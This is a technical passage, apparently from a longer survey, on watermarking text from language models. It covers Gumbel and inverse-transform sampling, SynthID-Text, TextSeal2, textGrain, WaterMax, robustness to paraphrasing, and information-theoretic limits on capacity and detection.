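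The weights let a designer trade one aim against another. With only the robustness cost, 67.5% of messages survived paraphrasing and perplexity was 8.16. With only the fluency cost, 38.2% survived and perplexity was 7.18. With all three costs, 73.5% survived and perplexity was 7.30. It isn't clear why the robustness cost helps so much, since Zhai and colleagues found that rewritten sentences land at random distances from the centres of their new clusters, wherever they started.

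Longer messages are still less likely to survive paraphrasing. On LLaMA-2-7B, paraphrasing by GPT-3.5-turbo left 76.2% of 8-bit messages intact, 37.1% of 16-bit ones and 14.7% of 32-bit ones. A 32-bit message also uses about four times as many sentences as an 8-bit one. If its four 8-bit parts survived independently, about 34% of 32-bit messages would survive, more than twice the observed rate.

The scheme is also weaker against an attacker who knows how it works. When the attacker knew the clusters and targeted sentences near their edges, the match rate for 8-bit messages fell from 76.2% to 29.6%.

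## Watermarks that leave the average output unchanged

The green list changes the odds of each word, but a key can instead leave the odds alone and supply the randomness that picks each word, as in ClockMark's countdown race. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed this at OpenAI in 2022, before the green-list paper appeared. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, he calls it the first watermark for language models as far as he knows, though he never published a paper on it.

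### Drawing a token with keyed numbers

In the weather sentence, the probabilities are 0.4 for "overcast", 0.4 for "grey" and 0.2 for "windy". In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the last few tokens determine a number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the embedder writes the candidate with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the candidate's probability. If the numbers are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the results are 0.28, 0.18 and 0.59, so the embedder writes "windy". In another context the numbers might be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which give 0.57, 0.41 and 0.08, so the embedder writes "overcast".

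To see that this favours no word in the long run, it helps to treat the choice as a race like ClockMark's, as Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, do. Each candidate's countdown starts at −ln R and runs at speed p. If R is uniformly random, the finishing time follows an exponential distribution with rate p. The probability that "overcast" finishes first is then

∫ 0.4e^(−0.4t) · e^(−0.4t) · e^(−0.2t) dt = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.4

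where t runs from zero to infinity. The first factor covers "overcast" finishing at time t, and the other two are the chances that "grey" and "windy" are still running. The same integral gives 0.4 for "grey" and 0.2 for "windy", so averaging over keys returns the model's own distribution. Researchers call the method exponential sampling, or Gumbel sampling after the distribution that −ln(−ln R) follows.

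The detector recomputes R for each token and adds up −ln(1 − R). Unmarked tokens score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The tokens that Gumbel sampling picks tend to have a high R, and choices like the one in the weather sentence average 1.80. A text of such choices reaches z = 4 after about 25 tokens, whereas a green list with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 needs about 60. For choices like the one in the Newton sentence, where one word has a probability of 0.99, Gumbel sampling needs about 7,000 tokens and the green list 14,000. Gumbel sampling therefore gives more evidence per choice without changing the odds of each word, but near-certain words still provide almost none.

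Inverse-transform sampling uses a single keyed number u to choose the next token. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each candidate token and as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains u. If "overcast", "grey" and "windy" take up 0 to 0.4, 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 1, then u = 0.55 gives "grey". Because u is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, each token is chosen with its original probability, whatever the order of the segments.

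The detector doesn't have the model's probabilities, so it can't work out the segments. It does have u and the order of the vocabulary, which the key shuffles at each position. In marked text, a high u tends to go with a token late in the order. For each token, the detector subtracts the midpoints from u and from the token's place in the order, then multiplies the two differences. It adds up these products over the text, much as a spread-spectrum detector correlates a picture with its carrier. On choices like the one in the weather sentence, the detector needs about 39 tokens to reach z = 4.

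### The tournament in SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. It samples candidate tokens from the model's own distribution, with duplicates allowed, and runs a knockout tournament among them. For each layer of the tournament, the key and the preceding tokens assign a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary. Candidates compete in pairs, a 1 beats a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The winners advance to the next layer, which uses new 0s and 1s, until one candidate remains.

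Suppose a tournament has a single layer, and "grey" gets a 1 while the other two words get a 0. "Grey" wins unless both candidates are other words, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so its chance rises from 0.4 to 0.64. "Overcast" falls to 0.24 and "windy" to 0.12. Other keys raise the chances of other words. Over all keys, each of the two candidates is equally likely to win, so the winner at every layer has the same distribution as a single ordinary draw.

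A tournament with 30 layers would need about a billion candidates, so in practice the program computes each layer's effect on the probabilities directly. The detector looks up the 0s and 1s that the key assigns to each token in the text and averages them. The result is one half on average for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Google's detector for developers can also return "uncertain", and its operator sets two thresholds to control the rates of false positives and false negatives.

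### Hidden by the key, not by faintness

A spread-spectrum mark goes unnoticed because each change is small. Gumbel sampling makes the largest possible change for any particular key. In the weather sentence, it raises the probability of "windy" from 0.2 to 1. The average shift for that sentence, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 1.05, the entire entropy of the choice. Zhao and colleagues used the same measure to limit the green list's effect to 0.5 per token at δ = 2. Nobody notices the larger shift because the model might have written "windy" anyway, and a reader without the key can't tell whether the key decided it.

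*Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (Tsur, Long et al., 2025) describes this with three people. Alice and Bob share a random number. Alice writes a token, Bob tests it for the watermark, and Charlie knows the method but not the number. For Charlie, the token's distribution is the average over all possible numbers. If that average equals the model's distribution, he can only guess whether the token is watermarked, even if he knows the model's probabilities exactly.

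The green list fails this test. For the Newton sentence with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the wrong word's probability, averaged over all colourings, rises from 1% to 2.3%. An observer without the key would therefore find more than twice as many errors as in unwatermarked text.

The closest image method is Natural Watermarking. As with a pure Gumbel watermark, the designer can't set the strength of the mark.

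Tests with readers mostly agree with the theory. Anthropic cites an experiment in which Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. However, *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) reports that SynthID-Text raised perplexity by 15.1 on the small model OPT-1.3B, compared with 4.8 and 4.9 for two versions of the green list. A mark that leaves each token's odds unchanged on average shouldn't raise perplexity. The cause may be the sampling settings or repeated contexts, where the guarantee doesn't hold.

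### When the key repeats

Suppose the weather sentence comes up twice. An unmarked model would end it with the same word both times in 36% of cases (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²). If the key and the preceding tokens are also the same, Gumbel sampling always repeats the word. Averaged over keys, each ending still has the right probabilities, but the pair of endings does not. The one-layer tournament that favours "grey" repeats its word 48% of the time, and adding layers raises the average repeat rate.

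*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) points out that, with a fixed key, Gumbel sampling therefore always produces the same answer to the same prompt. This is a nuisance for users who press "regenerate" to get a different answer. It also lets Charlie detect the watermark by asking the same question several times.

Repetition also happens within an answer, especially in code and long chains of reasoning. Sander and colleagues distinguish a watermark that preserves each token's probability from one that preserves the distribution of the whole answer. A scheme that reruns the same race whenever a context recurs preserves only each token's probability. SynthID-Text can fix this within an answer by drawing ordinary random numbers when a context recurs, but this leaves those tokens unmarked. ClockMark fixes it by resuming the old countdowns. Neither method restores variety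 between answers to the same prompt.

To vary its answers, the embedder needs randomness that doesn't come from the key, but some ways of adding it change the average output. For example, the embedder could add the keyed Gumbel noise to the model's scores and then sample from the result instead of taking the top token. The answers would vary again, but their average would no longer match the model's original probabilities. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the likelier one's average probability would drop to about 0.72.

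TextSeal, an earlier scheme from the same group at Meta, tosses a coin to decide which of two keys to use for each token. Its detector doesn't know which key produced a token, so it averages the scores from both. This halves the signal but reduces chance variation only by a factor of √2, so detection needs twice as much text. TextSeal2 instead turns the keyed number into a normal draw G and mixes it with a fresh normal draw η:

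ρG + √(1 − ρ²)·η

The mixture is again a standard normal draw, so for any ρ between 0 and 1, each token still wins the race with the probability the model gave it. At ρ = 0 the text carries no watermark, and at ρ = 1 the key determines every choice. The designer can therefore adjust the watermark's strength again, but raising it now reduces the variety between answers instead of the quality of each answer.

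OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, sets the same balance with an entropy budget. The key may account for a fixed share β of the randomness in each choice, and fresh random numbers supply the rest. The weather sentence has about 1.5 bits of entropy, so at β = 0.5 the key accounts for about 0.76 bits. The embedder divides the vocabulary into blocks, uses keyed scores to favour some blocks within the budget, picks a block, and draws the token at random from it.

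Sander and colleagues compared such schemes on 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B, with the variety between answers held equal and a false positive rate of 0.1%. They also tested speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model propose several tokens that the large model then accepts or rejects.

| Scheme | Detected, ordinary decoding | Detected, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
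| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

With ordinary decoding, all the schemes except TextSeal are within the margin of error of one another. Their results differ more with speculative decoding because the large model has to replace rejected tokens, and the replacements make up about a third of the text in the experiments. Earlier schemes either lose the watermark in the replacements or split it across keys. textGrain's own method for speculative decoding raises its figure to 84%, but accepts about 5% fewer tokens per round. TextSeal2's designers made the comparison and chose the conditions.

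Editing may make textGrain harder to detect to a greater degree than it does Gumbel sampling. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) model a text of n tokens in which a share n^(−p) still carries the mark and the model's uncertainty about each token is about n^(−q). As n grows, textGrain is detectable only when p + q is below 1/2, and Gumbel sampling only when 2p + q is below 1. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, for example, Gumbel sampling is detectable and textGrain is not. In a text of 10,000 tokens, these values mean that roughly 16% of the tokens still carry the mark and the most likely token usually has a probability of about 97%.

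Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the loss to how textGrain builds its keyed scores, not to the fresh randomness, because they can construct another scheme with the same entropy budget that remains detectable. The gap also depends on the detector, since Gumbel sampling has the same limit as textGrain if the operator simply adds up token scores.

### Aligning a text with a finite key sequence

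In the schemes described so far, the key for each token comes from the tokens before it. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, object that this favours the same short word sequences in every output, and that the repetition is noticeable in answers to requests such as "Give me a list of 20 movies." They instead generate one long sequence of random numbers in advance and share it with the detector. Each token uses the next number in the sequence and is chosen by either Gumbel or inverse-transform sampling.

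If every answer started at the beginning of the sequence, the same prompt would always give the same text. The embedder therefore starts each answer at a random point and wraps round at the end. As long as answers use separate stretches of the sequence, they are jointly indistinguishable from ordinary output. But a sequence of 256 numbers has only 256 starting points, so after about 20 answers to one prompt, two have probably started at the same place and are identical. With 4,096 numbers, this takes about 75 answers.

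The detector has no record of where in the key sequence a text began, and a deleted word puts the rest of the text out of step with the key, as in a marked sound recording. Kuditipudi and colleagues handle both problems by alignment. Their detector compares blocks of the text with every stretch of the key sequence and keeps the best match. It scores each match with a form of edit distance, which allows inserted, deleted and replaced tokens with a penalty.

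To turn that match into a p-value, the detector generates many fresh key sequences, finds the best match for each, and counts how often a fresh sequence fits the text at least as well as the real one. This needs no assumption about how people write. But with T fresh sequences, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(T + 1), so reaching a p-value of one in a million would require aligning about a million fresh sequences with the text.

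Lengthening the key sequence gives unmarked text more places to match by chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues find that the evidence weakens only linearly with the length of the sequence and strengthens exponentially with the length of the text. Going from 256 to 4,096 numbers in the sequence can make the p-value about 16 times larger, which a modest amount of extra text offsets. Computing time also grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Aligning a 200-token text with a sequence of 256 numbers in blocks of 50 tokens takes on the order of 128 million steps, and the detector has to repeat this for every fresh sequence.

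Gumbel sampling, the stronger of the two versions, allowed reliable detection of text from OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B at p ≤ 0.01 from 35 tokens, even after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. Fifty tokens were enough after translation into French or Russian and back. These are good results for such short passages, although the threshold is loose. Detection was much worse for Alpaca-7B, which answers instructions and has less choice of words. Its answers had a median length of around 100 tokens, but only about a quarter of them reached p ≤ 0.01.

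### Choosing among drafts

A provider can also leave the sampling unchanged and choose among finished texts. In the simplest version of the method that *WaterMax* (Giboulot and Furon, 2024) proposes, the model writes n ordinary answers and the provider publishes the one that scores highest under the key. At a false positive rate of one in a million, the provider needs about 700,000 answers for an even chance that the detector flags the best one.

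WaterMax therefore works in chunks. It generates perhaps ten drafts of the first chunk, keeps the one with the highest score, and continues from there. The best of ten standard normal scores averages 1.54, so 16 chunks give an expected z of √16 × 1.54, or 6.2, against a threshold of 4.75. The expected z depends on the number of chunks and drafts, not on the length of the text. By the same model, if editing randomizes 30% of the token scores, the expected z falls to 4.3 and the detection rate drops from about 99% to about 30%.

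In tests on Llama-3-8B, WaterMax was detectable in nearly every text at a false-alarm rate of one in a million, with almost no rise in perplexity. Giboulot and Furon present this as trading robustness against computation instead of quality. Generating their 296 test texts took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 6 minutes for the green list or Gumbel sampling. The drafts also have to differ, because words they share get the same scores, and many answers to a question such as "Who are you?" begin with "I am".

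Giboulot and Furon prove that picking the highest-scoring draft leaves the output unchanged on average with two drafts, but not with more. Suppose a chunk can take only two forms, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Three drafts will often include the common form twice and the rare form once. Identical drafts get identical scores, so the common form is chosen in half of those cases instead of two-thirds. Its overall probability falls to 0.75 with three drafts and 0.55 with ten. Giboulot and Furon argue that any particular chunk of real text is very improbable, so duplicates are rare and the distortion is negligible. This argument is more convincing for a story than for a short factual answer, where duplicates are more likely.

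*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) removes this distortion by making each of N drafts equally likely to win, averaged over keys, even when some are duplicates. So in the example, the common form would win two-thirds of the contests in which it appears twice.

The output is unchanged only on average over keys, so it can still be skewed under a fixed key. If a prompt has 20 equally likely openings and WaterMax generates ten drafts, the opening that scores highest under the key appears about 40% of the time instead of 5%. A user can see this skew by sending the same prompt a hundred times, but not from a single response.

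### Who uses them

Carmona and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark their models' text. They classify all three companies' schemes as the kind that changes how the program picks a token without changing each token's probability.

Anthropic announced its watermark on 14 August 2026 and describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, which belongs to a line of methods that began with Aaronson's proposal. The watermark applies worldwide because the company has no durable way to limit it by region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 support marking from their first day.

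OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, dated 5 October 2026, describes a phased rollout. According to Rijo, API customers anywhere could turn on textGrain for select models that day, while marking for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU was to follow over the coming weeks. OpenAI did not make it a global default. The claim by Carmona and colleagues is therefore accurate for customers who opted in, but for ChatGPT it depends on a rollout that had only just begun in October. In OpenAI's own tests on psychology texts, detection rose from about 80% at 200 tokens to about 95% at 400. Rates for mathematics were substantially lower. Only approved researchers and expert organizations can use the detector.

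The evidence for Google is less direct. Google's developer documentation describes SynthID-Text as an open tool that others can add to their own models. Sander and colleagues report that it runs in Gemini, and Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* dates that use to 2024. Google has at least used it on answers to real users, in the live experiment on Gemini's traffic.

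## What information theory allows, for signals and for text

Better schemes than those described so far may exist. Information theory can set limits on how well any scheme could perform, including schemes nobody has thought of. For pictures and sound, researchers worked out these limits around 2000 by treating watermarking as a contest between an embedder and an attacker. The comparable results for language models date mostly from 2025 and 2026, and nearly all of them leave out the attacker.

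### Two players with budgets

*Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding* (O'Sullivan and Moulin, 2003) defines hiding capacity as the value of a game between someone who hides information and someone who tries to destroy it. *The Gaussian Watermarking Game* (Cohen and Lapidoth) solves the game for a Gaussian host, a list of independent values that follow a bell curve.

The embedder hides a message in the host, changing it by an average squared amount of at most D1 per value. The attacker receives the marked version and may change it again by up to D2, measured the same way. The embedder and the detector share a secret key of any length. The attacker knows the method but not the key, and the detector doesn't know which attack to expect. The capacity is the largest number of message bits per host value that the detector can read with a chance of error that shrinks to zero as the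 host gets longer, whatever the attacker does within the D2 limit.

Suppose the attacker can only add noise that doesn't depend on the marked signal. Cohen and Lapidoth prove that the capacity is then

½ log₂(1 + D1/D2)

For D1 = 1 and D2 = 4, the capacity is ½ log₂ 1.25, or about 0.16 bits per value. A host of 10,000 values could therefore carry about 1,600 bits, even though the attacker is allowed four times as much distortion as the embedder.

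The formula does not depend on the host, even when the detector has no copy of it. This is surprising because a blind spread-spectrum detector treats the host as noise. If the host has a variance of 100, the rate for such a detector is only ½ log₂(1 + 1/104), or 0.007 bits per value, about 23 times less than the formula gives.

### Writing on dirty paper

In 1983, Costa showed how to avoid this loss in a model he called "writing on dirty paper". The writer sees the dirt on the sheet before writing, but the reader can't tell dirt from ink. Costa proved that a writer who adapts the message to the dirt loses no capacity.

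In a simple version, the embedder rounds a host value to the nearest even number to write a 0 and to the nearest odd number to write a 1. A value of 1,017.3 becomes 1,018 for a 0 and 1,017 for a 1. The detector rounds the value it receives to the nearest whole number and checks whether the result is even or odd, so it reads the bit correctly after any disturbance smaller than 0.5, however large the host value is.

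In the full method, the embedder and the detector use their shared key to generate a long list of random codewords and divide it into bins, one for each message. To send a message, the embedder searches that message's bin for the codeword v that best matches the host u. It then adds v − αu to the host, where α = D1/(D1 + D2), or 0.2 in the example. The detector finds the codeword closest to what it receives and reads the message from that codeword's bin.

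Gel'fand and Pinsker had published the general theory in 1980. Their capacity is the largest possible value of

I(V;Y) − I(V;U)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. V is the codeword, Y the received signal and U the host. I(V;Y) limits how many codewords the detector can tell apart, and I(V;U) is the price of having a suitable codeword in every bin. With a host power of 100, the detector can tell apart 1.32 bits' worth of codewords per value. Matching the host uses up 1.16 of those bits, which leaves 0.16 for the message.

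Reaching the limit this way is impractical, since even a host of 100 values would need a list of about 2¹³² codewords. But the theory shows that choosing the carrier without regard to the host, as in the original spread-spectrum method, wastes capacity when the detector is blind.

### Attacks that do more than add noise

An attacker with the same budget can do better by shrinking the marked signal before adding noise. With a host power of 10, for example, the best attack multiplies every value by 0.66 and adds noise of power 2.65, for a total squared change of 4. Cohen and Lapidoth describe this as essentially optimal lossy compression, because the attacker keeps as little information as the budget allows.

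The capacity of the full game is the largest value of ½ log₂(1 + s) that the embedder can reach by choosing A, the power of the marked signal, where

s = (D1/D2) × (1 − D2/A) × (1 − (A − σ² − D1)²/(4D1σ²))

and σ² is the power of the host. A larger A weakens the shrinking attack, as the second factor shows. The third factor is the share of the embedder's budget that remains for the message after the embedder has used some of it to strengthen the host. O'Sullivan and Moulin at first fixed A at σ² + D1, and according to Cohen and Lapidoth an updated version of their work agrees with the larger capacity. For σ² = 4, the fixed A gives 0.035 bits a value and the best A gives 0.057.

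The table shows the result for D1 = 1 and D2 = 4.

| Host power | Capacity, bits a value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.155 |
| Limit for noise alone | 0.161 |

When the host's power is 1, the embedder can raise the marked signal's power to at most 4, so the attacker can set every value to zero without exceeding the budget. Stronger hosts leave more room for a mark because erasing them uses more of the budget. This supports Cox and colleagues' choice to put their mark in a picture's largest coefficients.

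For a Gaussian host, the full game has the same capacity whether or not the detector has the original. The Gaussian host also has the highest capacity of all hosts with the same power. Cohen and Lapidoth compare it with a host whose values are all +σ or −σ. An attacker can round each marked value to the nearer one, so only changes at least as large as σ survive. If both budgets are 1% of the host's power, the Gaussian capacity is about 0.5 bits a value, while the two-valued host can carry at most 0.08 bits a value.

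Cohen (2001), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of Watermarking Systems*, also solves a game in which the host is a string of random bits and each player may flip a limited share of them. If the embedder may flip 10% and the attacker 15%, the capacity is 0.150 bits per position when the decoder has the original and 0.093 when it doesn't. The original therefore does help when a change replaces a value. Changing a word also replaces a value, so this game is a better guide to text than the Gaussian one.

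### Budgets that hold only on average

These capacities assume that every marked copy and every attacked copy stays within its budget. If the budgets only have to hold on average, the capacity is zero.

Suppose the marked signal has power 101 and the attacker may add an average distortion of 4 per value across all items. Blanking an item adds a distortion of 101 per value, so the attacker can blank about 4% of the items and leave the rest unchanged. No detector can read a message from a blanked item, so the error rate never falls below about 4%, whereas the definition of capacity requires it to approach zero.

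The zero capacity depends on that strict definition. Cohen notes that capacity is typically positive if the owner accepts some fixed rate of error. A film studio might well accept losing one mark in 25, particularly if removing the mark ruins the film.

### Detection as a test of independence

Text watermark detectors usually only have to determine whether a mark is present. In *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate the smallest share of marked texts that any such detector can miss. Their embedder and detector share a sequence of random numbers, called common randomness, which a real system would compute from its key. Like ClockMark's detector, theirs tests whether the text is independent of what the key produces.

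The false positive rate must be at most α for every possible text, including a sentence that somebody types over and over. So for each text, the detector can accept at most a share α of the possible random sequences. If the watermarked model writes a text x with probability P(x), the probability that it writes x and the detector accepts it is at most P(x) and also at most α. Adding up the rest over all texts gives the minimum miss rate:

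miss rate ≥ Σ max(P(x) − α, 0)

A model might give one answer to a question half the time and spread the other half over thousands of answers, each with a probability below 1%. If the false-positive rate is limited to α = 0.01, the common answer adds 0.5 − 0.01 to the minimum miss rate, and the rare answers add nothing. At least 49% of marked texts therefore escape detection under any scheme.

Changing the output distribution lowers the minimum miss rate. He and colleagues measure the change by total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some answers to others. With a distortion of ε = 0.1, the embedder can move 0.1 of the total probability from the common answer to rare ones. This lowers the common answer's probability to 0.4 and the minimum miss rate to 39%, but about one answer in ten then differs from what the unmarked model would have given.

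In longer texts with real choices, the minimum miss rate soon becomes negligible. Suppose a text consists only of choices like the one in the weather sentence. At the false positive rate for z = 4, about 3 in 100,000, the minimum miss rate is 18% after 10 choices, 2% after 11 and zero after 12. Gumbel sampling needs about 25 such choices to reach an average z of 4, and the green list with δ = 2 needs about 60. Known schemes therefore leave much of the available evidence unused, although robustness may account for some of the gap.

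He and colleagues also construct a scheme that reaches the limit. For a single word, let α be 0.25 and let the common randomness be one number between 0 and 1. The embedder writes "overcast" if the number is below 0.25, "grey" if it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and "windy" if it is between 0.5 and 0.7. Above 0.7, it tosses a coin between "overcast" and "grey". The words keep their original probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The detector accepts a word only if the number lies in that word's interval, so it misses the 30% of cases where the number is above 0.7. Accepting those cases would raise the false positive rate above the 25% limit for the two likelier words.

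When no text has a probability above α, this scheme embeds the watermark by inverse-transform sampling, as Kuditipudi and colleagues do. Their detector doesn't reach the limit, however, because it doesn't reserve a separate region of the random numbers for each text.

In this construction the detector has to know the model's probabilities. He and colleagues prove that matching the distribution of the random numbers to the model doesn't lower the minimum miss rate, but it lets a fixed detector reach that minimum without the model. The random numbers then depend on the model's probabilities, so the embedder and the detector need a way to share them. The construction also assigns random numbers to whole texts, whereas a language model writes one token at a time. He and colleagues say that using it in practice would require a token-by-token version and a workable way to generate the shared random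 numbers.

### What the two theories leave out

| | Gaussian game | Independence test |
|---|---|---|
| Host | A finished list of values | None: the model's distribution over texts |
| Imperceptibility | Squared change to the values | Change in the output distribution |
| Attacker | Any change within a budget | None |
| Key | Unlimited, reaches the detector intact | Unlimited, reaches the detector intact |
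| Result | Message bits per value | Minimum miss rate |

The formula of He and colleagues doesn't include an attacker, and they leave paraphrasing to future work. Their minimum miss rate still applies under attack, because an attacker can always do nothing, but it gives little indication of how much an attack could raise the miss rate. With uniform random numbers, their optimal scheme has no robustness. Each text has its own region of random numbers, and the regions don't overlap. If an editor changes one word, the random numbers still lie in the original text's region, but the detector checks the edited text's region, so it always misses the watermark. A scheme that survives editing has to accept many similar texts for the same random numbers, and the formula doesn't show how much this weakens detection.

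The Gaussian game includes an attacker, but it measures damage by comparing each value with the value in the same position. Cohen points out that a shifted or rotated picture can look the same to a viewer and still count as badly distorted under this measure. Removing one sample from a recording would therefore far exceed a small distortion limit, so the theory does not cover attacks that make a detector lose alignment with the signal. As partial remedies, Cohen mentions marking a representation that such changes hardly affect, or using some of the embedder's allowed distortion for a signal that helps the detector realign.

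Assuming an unlimited key matters less than it seems. Cohen cites a result by Ahlswede that in many cases a number of codebooks proportional to n² is enough for a host of n values, which for 10,000 values means a key of roughly 27 bits. Assuming that the key reaches the detector undamaged is a stronger assumption, because in most text schemes an edit can prevent the detector from recovering the keys for the words that follow. Neither theory can show how much robustness is lost this way, or how much detection suffers when the detector must search for the right key among many.

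The Gaussian game also involves only one marked copy, so it doesn't cover what an attacker learns from an archive of works marked with the same key, a quantity Cayre and colleagues calculated.

Dirty-paper coding also requires the embedder to see the whole host before it marks anything, but an ordinary language model doesn't know the probabilities for its tenth word until it has written the first nine. Cohen didn't expect his results to carry over to an embedder that learns the host as it goes.

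### Optimised couplings for a single token

In May 2025, Tsur and colleagues applied this kind of theory to the choice of one token. They looked for the best coupling between the model's token and a random value that the embedder and the detector share. A coupling is a joint distribution of two random quantities that leaves the distribution of each unchanged.

In the weather sentence, suppose a random split puts "overcast" in one half of the vocabulary and the other two words in the other half, and a shared random bit determines which half is preferred. If the half without "overcast" is preferred, the embedder always chooses from it. If the half with "overcast" is preferred, the embedder writes "overcast" 80% of the time and otherwise takes a word from the other half. "Overcast" therefore appears 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time, as in the unmarked model. The word comes from the preferred half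 90% of the time, compared with 50% for unmarked text.

The rate is 75% when averaged over every way of splitting the three words. The green list with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 reaches 76%, but it changes the average output. The split has to be random because a fixed split gives no evidence when all the likely words fall in the same half. In that worst case, if the shared value has k equally likely possibilities, the token matches it only at the chance rate of 1/k.

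Tsur and colleagues also derive a limit on how well any coupling can work on one token. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a token is watermarked, and the detector has to guess the result. If the watermark leaves the average output unchanged and the shared value is a single bit, the detector is right at most 75% of the time. With ten possible shared values the limit is 95%, though only when the model's choice has enough entropy. They also find the vocabulary split that performs best in the worst case when the detector doesn't know the model's probabilities. The worst case is taken over distributions whose most likely token stays below a given probability. These results describe undamaged tokens, so they narrow the gap between theory and practical generation but not the gap in robustness.

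### The price of a message and its key

Messages make the false positive limit stricter. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*, require that neither the text nor the random numbers reveal the message on their own. The detector then has to share its false positive allowance equally among the m possible messages, and the minimum error rate becomes

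Σ max(P(x) − α/m, 0)

With α = 0.01 and no message, this minimum reaches zero after 6 choices like the one in the weather sentence. A 16-bit message lowers α/m to about 1.5 in 10 million and raises the number of choices needed to 18. For very long texts with an unchanged output distribution, the highest possible rate is the model's entropy per token, about 1.5 bits for the weather sentence. The paper assumes the detector is given the random numbers directly, but notes that practical detectors have to extract them from the text.

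Guo, Kann and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking*, calculate how much key a hidden message needs. They study models that can work on several tokens together, such as diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes. The embedder can see the probabilities for a whole block before choosing any of its tokens, so the theory of Gel'fand and Pinsker applies. The host is now the list of next-token distributions, which the embedder knows and the detector doesn't. The capacity is again I(U;X) − I(U;S), where U is the codeword, X the text and S the distributions. The output must also become indistinguishable from the unmarked model's as blocks grow longer, whichever message it carries.

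In the simplest example, the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens, and every pair of tokens in the vocabulary is equally common. The embedder and detector agree on a split of the vocabulary into two halves, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. The embedder can choose the bit only when the two candidates fall in different halves, which happens about half the time with a large vocabulary. The scheme therefore carries 0.5 bits per token, so the two-way split loses half of the one bit of entropy in each choice. If each token is its own codeword, the capacity formula gives the full bit, even though the detector doesn't know the candidates.

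The two-way split also needs 0.5 bits of secret key per token. The message replaces the random numbers that would normally choose the tokens, so without encryption the same message would push every text in the same direction. Encrypting it with fresh key bits makes it look random. A 200-token answer would need 100 new key bits, and a million such answers would need 100 million. A real system would probably generate these bits from a short master key, which protects against observers with limited computing power but does not meet the theorem's guarantee.

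Guo and colleagues tested their coding method on the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, with 50 prompts and blocks of eight tokens. The method carried 0.375 bits a token with a bit error rate below 10%, when the model's average entropy was 0.5 bits a token. Using more keys at first made the output harder to tell from unmarked text, and the best result came near the predicted three key bits per block, or eight keys. Beyond eight keys, the output became easier to tell apart again, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the short blocks. The number of cases to calculate grows exponentially with text length. The method also gives the detector detailed knowledge of the model's distributions, and the paper includes no attacker.

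### Naming one user among many

A provider may want to know which of its users generated a text. In *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study schemes that give each of N users a separate key and leave the output unchanged on average. They prove that identifying the user takes about (log N)/h tokens, where h is the entropy per token. With a million users and as much entropy per token as the choice in the weather sentence, that is about 13 tokens.

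The method relies on the text being unlikely, because the chance that an innocent user's key would produce exactly the same text equals the text's own probability. If that probability is below δ/N, where N is the number of users, the provider can name the user whose key fits, and the chance of accusing any given innocent user is at most δ/N. For a million users and δ = 0.01, the text's probability must be below one in 100 million, which takes about 18 choices like the one in the weather example.

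A more obvious method waits until no innocent key is likely to fit by chance. In measurements on GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, this takes about 1.6 times as long. For near-certain choices like the one in the Newton sentence, the same formulas give about 2.8 times.

A watermark that changes each next-token distribution only slightly is subject to a different limit. If the change is at most Δ per token, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence in natural-logarithm units, any method that names a user from n tokens is wrong at least

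1 − (nΔ + ln 2)/ln N

of the time. A green list with δ = 1 has Δ of at most 0.125. On 100 tokens where the green words start with half the probability, a detector that already has the right user's key gets an average z of 4.6, enough to flag most such texts. But if the provider has a billion users and doesn't know which key to use, any method names the wrong person at least 36% of the time.

Li and colleagues prove their log N/h result with a decoder that checks whether a key reproduces the text exactly, so changing one word can make the decoder fail. They leave open how many tokens a provider needs to identify a user after someone has edited the text.

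## WaterPool and the conflict between key space and key restoration

A text detector can't score a token until it has the key that the embedder used at that position. In *WaterPool*, Huang and Wan (2024) call recovering this key "key restoration" and argue that it causes much of the trade-off between an unnoticeable watermark and a robust one. Kirovski and Malvar had a similar problem with music, where the detector had to try many alignments of one carrier, but a language-model provider may have to try millions of keys.

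### Key modules and mark modules

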